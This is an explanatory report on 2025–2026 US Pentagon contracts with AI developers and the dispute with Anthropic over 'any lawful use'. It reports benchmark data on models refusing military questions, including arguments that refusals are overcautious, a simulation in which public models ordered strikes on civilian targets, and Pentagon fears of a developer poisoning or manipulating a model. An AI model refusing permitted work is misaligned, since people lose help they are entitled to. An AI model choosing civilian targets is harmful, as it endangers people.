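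CDAO also listed other ways military staff were already getting access to generative models. One was Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the drone-footage project Google left after its employees protested.

OpenAI and the Pentagon gave different accounts of what OpenAI would do. When OpenAI announced the deal in June, it said it would show how AI could improve the department's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence. It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The Pentagon, as quoted in Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk’s xAI*, said OpenAI would build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both accounts can be true if OpenAI was describing the early projects and the Pentagon was describing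 the whole contract, but people who read only OpenAI's post would not have known that it had agreed to work on warfighting.

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

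Under the contracts, the Pentagon could also give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its operations and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and what future ones might do. Google would also tell the Pentagon how America's adversaries were using AI and lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated crisis.

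Under another provision, the companies would forecast the risks of AI models that did not exist yet, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Khlaaf thought their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and focused on dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. These objections are a good reason for the Pentagon to get independent assessments as well, but a weaker reason to stop asking the developers, who know more than anyone else about what they are about to release.

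Some of this was already public. Anthropic had announced in July 2025 that it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", help anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical insights and feedback with the department. The documents add the explicit aim of military advantage and show how much the companies were expected to shape the Pentagon's plans as well as supply its software.

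Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, drew a harsher conclusion, telling The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages that The Intercept quoted don't establish this. They mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and an autonomous system could be a supply truck rather than a weapon. But the Pentagon added deliverables in later versions of the contracts and redacted their descriptions, so the redactions may well cover the most sensitive work.

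Goodfriend also thought the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended, because both companies had agreed to work on autonomous systems long before. This doesn't follow without knowing which systems they had in mind, since a company can help a drone fly home and still refuse to let it choose whom to attack.

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for almost all its staff, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models (War Department, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) put the number of military and civilian personnel at three million.

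GenAI.mil was not on a classified network, and Google's service was authorised at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the platform in a memo to personnel. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that the memo described tasks like writing documents and doing research. A deal to add xAI's Grok followed later that month, according to Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*. OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the platform in February 2026. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) listed uses such as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and producing compliance checklists.

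Hardly any of GenAI.mil's uses would trouble the people who had objected to military AI, so they support the argument that the old bans were too broad. The "warfighting" work that the same companies had agreed to five months earlier needs a separate justification.

### How a government model can differ from the public one

A developer can change where the model runs, what it has learned, what it refuses, and which filters screen its inputs and outputs. Only some of these changes affect what a soldier or an analyst can get the model to do.

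ChatGPT Gov changed only the hosting. It ran in the agency's own cloud, with the same model and rules that other customers had. Hosting can still affect how well a developer enforces its rules, because the developer may see very little of what customers do on a classified network.

Developers can also train a model on government material. Anthropic said that Claude Gov was better than its other models at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at languages and dialects important to national security, and at interpreting cybersecurity data. OpenAI and Anduril planned to train models on drone data. Such training makes a model more useful for military work but doesn't necessarily make it less likely to refuse that work.

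Changes to refusals are more contentious, and Anthropic has acknowledged making one. It listed among Claude Gov's improvements that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The most natural explanation is fairly harmless. An ordinary model might treat a document marked "secret" as a leak and refuse to summarise it, which would make the model useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. But Anthropic did not say which requests Claude Gov accepts that public Claude refuses, or how large the difference is. Claude Gov may also refuse less often when asked to help with, say, choosing targets, though the announcement contains no evidence that it does.

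Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. This is a claim about which tests Anthropic ran, not about their results. If the models refuse less by design, the results presumably differed on at least some questions.

Filters are the easiest part to change, because a developer can switch off a classifier for one customer, or adjust it to block less, without further training. None of the announcements of these products mentions doing so. OpenAI wrote that the ChatGPT models on GenAI.mil had safeguards "at the model and platform level" that supported "all lawful uses". This might mean that OpenAI had adjusted the safeguards so that they would not block any lawful request, or only that it considered the product suitable for lawful work in general. Later that month, when it explained its agreement for classified networks, OpenAI said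 that it was unwilling to "remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but it did not say which safeguards were key.

### Does Anthropic's constitution cover Claude Gov?

Anthropic trains Claude using a long document it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. In the current version, dated January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize or concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that behaved this way might refuse to help with some kinds of domestic surveillance even if the contract allowed them.

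Anthropic has not promised that its constitution for Claude covers its government models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), a law professor's critique of the constitution, quotes Anthropic's statement that it wrote the document for its "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic added that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". It also told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

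Abiri concludes that the constitution "does not govern" the models that Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. This claim goes further than either of Anthropic's statements. A model that doesn't fully fit the constitution may fit most of it, and Anthropic's phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open that some military models are trained on the same text. The military has used ordinary Claude models, such as those in Palantir's software, as well as government-specific ones. But Abiri is right that nobody can rely on the constitution to predict what Claude Gov will refuse, which is what matters most to an outsider. Abiri suspects that there may be no published rules for such models.

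### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

An amended version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, numbered P00003, required the company to test and refine "Mission Models" on national security problems, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). It defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The unredacted parts of the contract do not specify the problems or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

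According to a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version, P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

The Intercept then contacted OpenAI for comment. Within hours of confirming the document, the Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested in an interview that the document might have been a draft and that there could be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released records and the real contract. He promised a full account of how the wrong document had been released and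 confirmed, but later stopped answering The Intercept's questions. Some days after the interview, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the correct one, though there was no definite date.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the company had never agreed to the phrase and that the department had removed it from an early draft. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

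The signature of 6 February doesn't settle the question. OpenAI signed something numbered P00003, but a draft and a final version of the same amendment could easily carry the same number. OpenAI's account is therefore plausible, and the company stated it without qualification. Against it, The Intercept had requested only final documents, and the government's own lawyer first confirmed that this was one. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon could have ended the argument by publishing the executed version. The Intercept asked each of them for it and got it from neither. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, as it disclosed in its report.)

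The draft shows what the Pentagon asked for, even if OpenAI is right about the contract. The denials concern a phrase, and neither Evans nor Bliss said whether OpenAI had supplied models that refuse less than the public ones. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February, for use on classified networks, has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

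Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". But a model that rarely refuses can still have filters, monitoring and contractual limits around it, so a low refusal rate would remove one safeguard and not necessarily the others. On a classified network, refusals might be the safeguard a developer needs most, because they work even when the developer can't see what the customer is doing.

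### How often do models refuse military requests?

Published tests give some idea of why a military customer might ask for fewer refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the most direct one in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military, and believe these models should never refuse a legitimate military question. They had US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, write 221 realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. They put these questions to 31 public models and three of EdgeRunner's own.

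A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a language model judged whether the response was a refusal for safety or policy reasons, an evasive answer, or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank responses separately, since these probably came from filters around the model. The table shows results for some of the public models, as percentages of the veterans' questions.

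| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9 | 52.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

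The veterans picked questions likely to cause trouble, so these are not the refusal rates that soldiers would meet in their daily work. EdgeRunner has kept the questions private for security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether a sensible model should have answered them. It also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models don't suit the military. But none of this explains the large differences between models given the same questions. OpenAI's models were among the most likely to refuse, and if the Pentagon saw similar results in its own trials, it had a practical reason to raise refusals with OpenAI in particular.

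Refusal rates also depend heavily on how a developer sets up a model. A fast version of Grok 4.1 refused 42% of the questions when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned first. Training on military material made little difference in the one case where FitzGerald and colleagues tested a model before and after. EdgeRunner built one of its military models from an open OpenAI model that refused 97.0% of the questions, and the military version refused 96.7%. Training a model for defence work therefore does not necessarily make it refuse less, and a developer who wants fewer refusals probably has to target refusals specifically.

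*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models almost never refused questions about military law and ethics. With partial funding from the US Office of Naval Research, the researchers wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and gave them to 21 models. Most models never refused, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, for a Qwen model. One question asked which rule limited an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The few refused questions included some about when troops may fire, where words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger the models' safety training.

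The two results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of questions. Johns and colleagues asked models to identify a rule, and had checked the questions by hand to avoid violent content. FitzGerald and colleagues chose questions that a model was likely to treat as dangerous. GPT-5 Mini, which was given both tests, refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of the legal ones. A developer could therefore truthfully report either a very high or a very low refusal rate for the same model, and a contract that called for "minimal" refusals would mean little unless it also specified the questions.

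Neither group tested Claude Gov or OpenAI's custom national security models, which only government customers can use. Only the developers and those customers can measure how much less the models refuse.

A low refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the help. Drinkall ran 90 simulated international crises in which public versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as governments and chose what to attack. All three chose some civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. Because the crises were simulated and the models weren't trained for military use, the results don't predict what a government-specific model would do in a real headquarters. But they suggest that the Pentagon's choice of supplier could matter as much as how often the supplier's model refuses.

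## Why did the Pentagon demand "any lawful use", and why did Anthropic refuse?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was mostly about the terms of the contract, not how often Claude refused requests. The Pentagon wanted a clause that let it use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would permit nearly all of those uses but insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

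### From private complaints to a general rule

Officials in the Trump administration were unhappy with Anthropic's terms well before the dispute became public. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because it would not allow tasks such as the surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials complained that the terms were vague and worried that Anthropic enforced them selectively, based on politics. They had a point about vagueness, since Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance" for police work, while OpenAI forbade "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that monitoring with legal authority was acceptable. Some contractors could not easily switch, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model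 cleared for top secret work.

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is the under secretary for research and engineering, had taken charge of AI at the Pentagon that August, and he led the talks with Anthropic. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do" in Anthropic's contract language, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing the first deals. But the Trump administration awarded Anthropic its $200 million contract in July 2025 and accepted the usage restrictions at the time, as Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

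That autumn, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two limits. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits.

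The Department of War (2026) made the demand a general rule on 9 January, in a memo on AI strategy from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to behave as people intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he was accepting the kind of risk that worried Anthropic.

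The memo also left Michael less room to compromise, because after 9 January he would have needed an exception to his boss's order to agree to special terms for one supplier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. On 15 January Amodei detailed his proposed restrictions and wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise. Michael called the restrictions "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei objected that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

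### Questions about the Venezuela operation

On 3 January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in a raid. The military reportedly used Claude for the operation through Palantir's software. An Anthropic executive later spoke to someone at Palantir about this, and the two sides have never agreed on what was said.

In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said the Anthropic executive had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Michael went further, telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been trying to obtain classified information and had implied that it might withdraw the software or add a restriction that would stop an operation. He called the episode the "trigger point" of the talks. Anthropic denied discussing Claude's use in specific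 operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Anthropic's denial is consistent with its executive having asked a technical question that a nervous Palantir executive took as a threat. Lin found that the government's records did not show whether the Anthropic executive was concerned about Claude's abilities, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. It is undisputed that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools in that operation.

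Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the question was reasonable. She told the defence news site DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", so a supplier might well ask what the customer was doing and how to help it do that safely (*Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*). An awkward question is weak evidence that Anthropic would have cut off troops in the middle of a fight, though Michael could fairly reply that a company with no need to know should not ask about a secret raid.

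### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

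Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose contractors closer to its vision, and offered to help it switch to another supplier without disrupting operations.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

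The formal letter, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic's products from contracts involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers who also worked for the Pentagon that they could still use Claude for all other work. Anthropic sued, and by the autumn two federal courts had ruled in opposite ways on two versions of the designation.

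The negotiations continued after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The remaining disagreement over wording may have been small, or Michael may have hoped that the designation would make Amodei give way.

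### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two powers that Hegseth could have had in mind. The first lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, but it wouldn't have helped the Pentagon, which already had Claude.

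The second power is broader. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government used this power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested its limits.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks that whether the government could compel Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that it had never offered anyone an unrestricted Claude and that the law does not clearly let officials order a new product. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because by default a company may reject an order for something it does not supply.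 Rozenshtein considers the question open, though he thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

The Pentagon would have had a harder time making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and if a company's training choices are a form of expression, compelling it to change them could violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. The FBI relied on a weaker statute, but one judge refused its request, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power.

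The Pentagon might not have needed Claude to be retrained. Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. An order removing the contract terms would therefore have ended the two limits as legal obligations, though Claude's training might still have led it to refuse some requests.

Amodei pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Both could be true up to a point, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But if Hegseth really feared sabotage, it would have been odd to force Anthropic to keep supplying software for weapons and intelligence. The threats make more sense as two ways of putting pressure on the company. The administration chose the designation and, Lawfare reported, apparently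 dropped the idea of using the Act. Trump still warned that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

### What the two limits would forbid

The surveillance limit covers mass monitoring of people in the United States. It allows foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, both of which Amodei said he supported. An analyst could use Claude to translate and summarise intercepted messages between officers of a foreign army. But the Pentagon could not buy the location records of every phone in Chicago and have Claude combine them with web browsing histories to work out who attends which mosque or protest.

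Many real tasks fall between these examples. In an interview for *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice explained that intelligence agencies collect Americans' messages even when they watch foreigners, because communications travel over global networks. Data brokers also sell datasets that include both Americans and foreigners. If an analyst asks Claude to search such a dataset for a foreign arms dealer, the search will involve Americans' data too, and it is unclear how much of this would count as "mass domestic surveillance". The limit does not protect foreigners, and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of people in other countries.

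The weapons limit depends on whether a person decides on each attack. Claude could analyze drone footage and propose targets if an officer approved every strike. Amodei also defended "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine", which would presumably include a drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has picked. The limit would forbid using Claude to control a group of drones that searched a town for enemy fighters and killed them without a person approving each attack.

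Michael's favourite counterexamples were about defence. He asked Anthropic to imagine hundreds of drones descending on a base while everyone slept. People could not shoot them all down, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Read literally, the limit forbids using that system, because no person would choose each target. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception. He then raised the case of a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to react, and said Anthropic again thought an exception might be possible.

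Both examples involve shooting down machines. Lin described the weapons restriction in the Pentagon's terms as a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", and a laser that burns up unmanned drones may not be lethal. A written exception for defence against drones and missiles might therefore have met these objections without letting a machine target people. But Michael wrote to Amodei that the Pentagon did not distinguish defensive from offensive weapons. He was right that one system can often do both jobs, since software that tracks an incoming drone could also track a lorry full of soldiers, but a contract can still allow the first use and forbid the second.

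### The Pentagon's case

Michael's central argument, which he made to DefenseScoop, was that it was "not democratic" to let one company add policies beyond what Congress had passed. He said that Congress writes the laws on surveillance, the president signs them and agencies issue regulations. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but not Anthropic's leaders. The argument applies even if Anthropic's rules are good. If one supplier can forbid a lawful kind of surveillance because it thinks the law is out of date, another could forbid strikes on a country whose cause its founders support.

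Amodei answered that the Pentagon could buy from another company. That is normally a good argument, but it was weaker in February 2026, when Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks. Without a quick replacement, the Pentagon would have found Anthropic's terms hard to reject. The senior official who spoke to Axios admitted that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

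The Pentagon also argued that the limits would put Anthropic inside the chain of command. According to Michael, when he raised the hypersonic missile scenario, Anthropic's negotiators told him to "just call me" whenever he needed an exception. In a court declaration, he dated this exchange to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Anthropic called his account "patently false", while Michael said that 20 people in the room could confirm it. If his account is true, the objection is serious, because the military would have no time to call a company with a missile 90 seconds away, and should not have to.

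But a fixed rule would not have created this problem, because a contract that forbids a use in advance gives the supplier no part in particular decisions. Anthropic may have made its position look more intrusive by trying to be flexible, since an exception that requires a telephone call does involve the supplier. Michael also complained more generally that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. The official quoted by Axios similarly saw "considerable gray area" around both limits and thought it unworkable to negotiate each use separately. The two sides could avoid such negotiations only by defining the limits more precisely or dropping them.

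The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail during an operation, either because Anthropic interfered or because of how it had trained the model. Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", Fortune (2026) reported. Semafor reported him saying that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution and culture. In the majority opinion of a federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

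Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a raid, because it had no means to access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or its contractor had installed it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. A deployed model does not change by itself. The fear about training is harder to dismiss, because Hegseth wanted each new model within weeks of its release, and each would come with whatever behavior its developer had trained into it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test models before using them, but testers may not think to try the requests that a model will refuse.

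The government gave the court one example of Claude refusing government work. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had done this maliciously, and the company worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a developer can obstruct a government customer without meaning to. An "any lawful use" clause would not by itself have prevented it, because a contract does not change how a model behaves. At most, the clause gives the developer a reason to remove refusals the customer dislikes.

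Michael's last and weakest argument was that the law already set limits, including Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons. Those rules are mainly in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. Toh explained that the directive sets up a process for senior officials to review and possibly approve fully autonomous weapons, and does not ban them. Congress has required the Pentagon to report when it waives its safeguards, but that requirement does not prohibit waivers. In his January memo, Hegseth told Michael to create a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. Hegseth did not mention the directive, but his order gave anyone relying on internal policy for protection reason to worry.

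### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that current leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and did not consider them wrong in principle. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

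Anthropic had good reason to want a limit that did not depend on the Pentagon's tests. The maker of a product often knows best where it fails, and companies in other industries refuse to approve uses they consider unsafe. The Pentagon could reply that it tests its own weapons, has far more combat experience than Anthropic, and would reject a model that performed badly. If its tests were good enough, the limit would be unnecessary. But Hegseth had just told the department to treat delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and had listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

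On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These scattered records used to be of limited use because people had to read and connect them. A model can automatically assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" for millions of people at once. Congress never had to decide whether to allow this when nobody could do it, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that voters would accept it.

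Michael thought this was hypocritical. He complained to Pirate Wires that AI companies themselves buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale", yet Anthropic objected when the Pentagon wanted to use such data. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar but friendlier point, telling Hendrix that AI companies that oppose mass surveillance should support stronger privacy laws, even though such laws would restrict how they build their own products. But the government's use of the same data raises a separate danger because, unlike a company that trains a model on people's posts, the government can send soldiers or police to their homes.

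Michael also said that domestic surveillance was "not our business", since the Pentagon is neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security. That is true of most of the department, but Toh pointed out that it includes the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Pirate Wires said the Pentagon also uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles. Bulk data may have been the hardest issue to settle. Coinlive, summarising an internal memo by Amodei, reported that the Pentagon asked near the end of the talks to remove a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data".

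Anthropic could also fairly say that it had already made large concessions. Its first government exceptions kept the ban on malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted some intelligence collection and even offensive cyber operations. Amodei listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude and expressed no regret about it. PPC Land reported that he told CBS News the two limits left about 98 or 99% of uses open. That figure is a rough impression, but it fits Lin's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions.

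These concessions also suggest that Michael's complaint had some merit. If the terms he read in August 2025 did forbid planning a strike, they were a poor fit for an army, and Anthropic was right to loosen them. By February, though, he was objecting to far fewer restrictions.

Finally, Amodei claimed that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had "not been a barrier" to the military's adoption and use of Claude. Anthropic's knowledge was limited, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and might not have heard about an officer who gave up on an idea after reading the terms. But the Pentagon was in a position to know, and Michael gave reporters only hypothetical cases in which the weapons limit would get in the way. The limits therefore seem to have hindered the military little by that point, though they could have hindered it more later, as models became good enough for the weapons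 that both Michael and Amodei expected.

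## What did the developers that accepted the demand agree to?

On 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day and said the deal had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. xAI had reached an agreement a few days before. Google followed that spring, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Only OpenAI has published enough of its contract for outsiders to argue about the wording in detail.

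### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI announced three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The limits on surveillance and weapons sound much like Anthropic's, but the contract clauses OpenAI published with them are narrower.

The main clause adds that the Pentagon's lawful purposes must be "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". "Applicable law" only repeats "lawful", and the Pentagon decides its own operational requirements. The protocols might add a limit, but the clause does not name any. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), Howard and Versweyveld doubted that anyone could stop the military from setting these protocols itself. They founded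 the company Virgil Law, and Versweyveld is an expert on contract law.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what some other rule already forbids. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision on each attack. If senior officials approved a swarm of drones that picked its own targets, the clause would apparently let OpenAI's model direct it. The Pentagon could also argue that a model does not act "independently" if an officer launched the swarm and can call it back.

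OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that the same laws and policies already require a person to approve. If no rule requires a person to decide whom to bar from a military base, for example, the Pentagon could leave that decision to the model.

The February clause on intelligence work requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (which protects people from unreasonable searches), two surveillance and security statutes, and Executive Order 12333 (which governs intelligence gathering). It also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". A monitoring programme with any rule attached, such as a limit on how long analysts may keep the data, is arguably not "unconstrained". The president can also amend the executive order without Congress's approval.

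After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stronger language, which OpenAI published on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and ...". The Pentagon also "understands" that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by using personal information bought from companies.

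The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit the ban to what someone means to do, so it does not seem to protect Americans whose data an analyst sees while looking for a foreigner. In American intelligence law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student in Boston is probably not protected either.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services, and that serving them would need "a new agreement". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that this would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract. A modification sounds like a smaller step than a new agreement, and the two sides could make one without telling the public.

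### Which version of the law?

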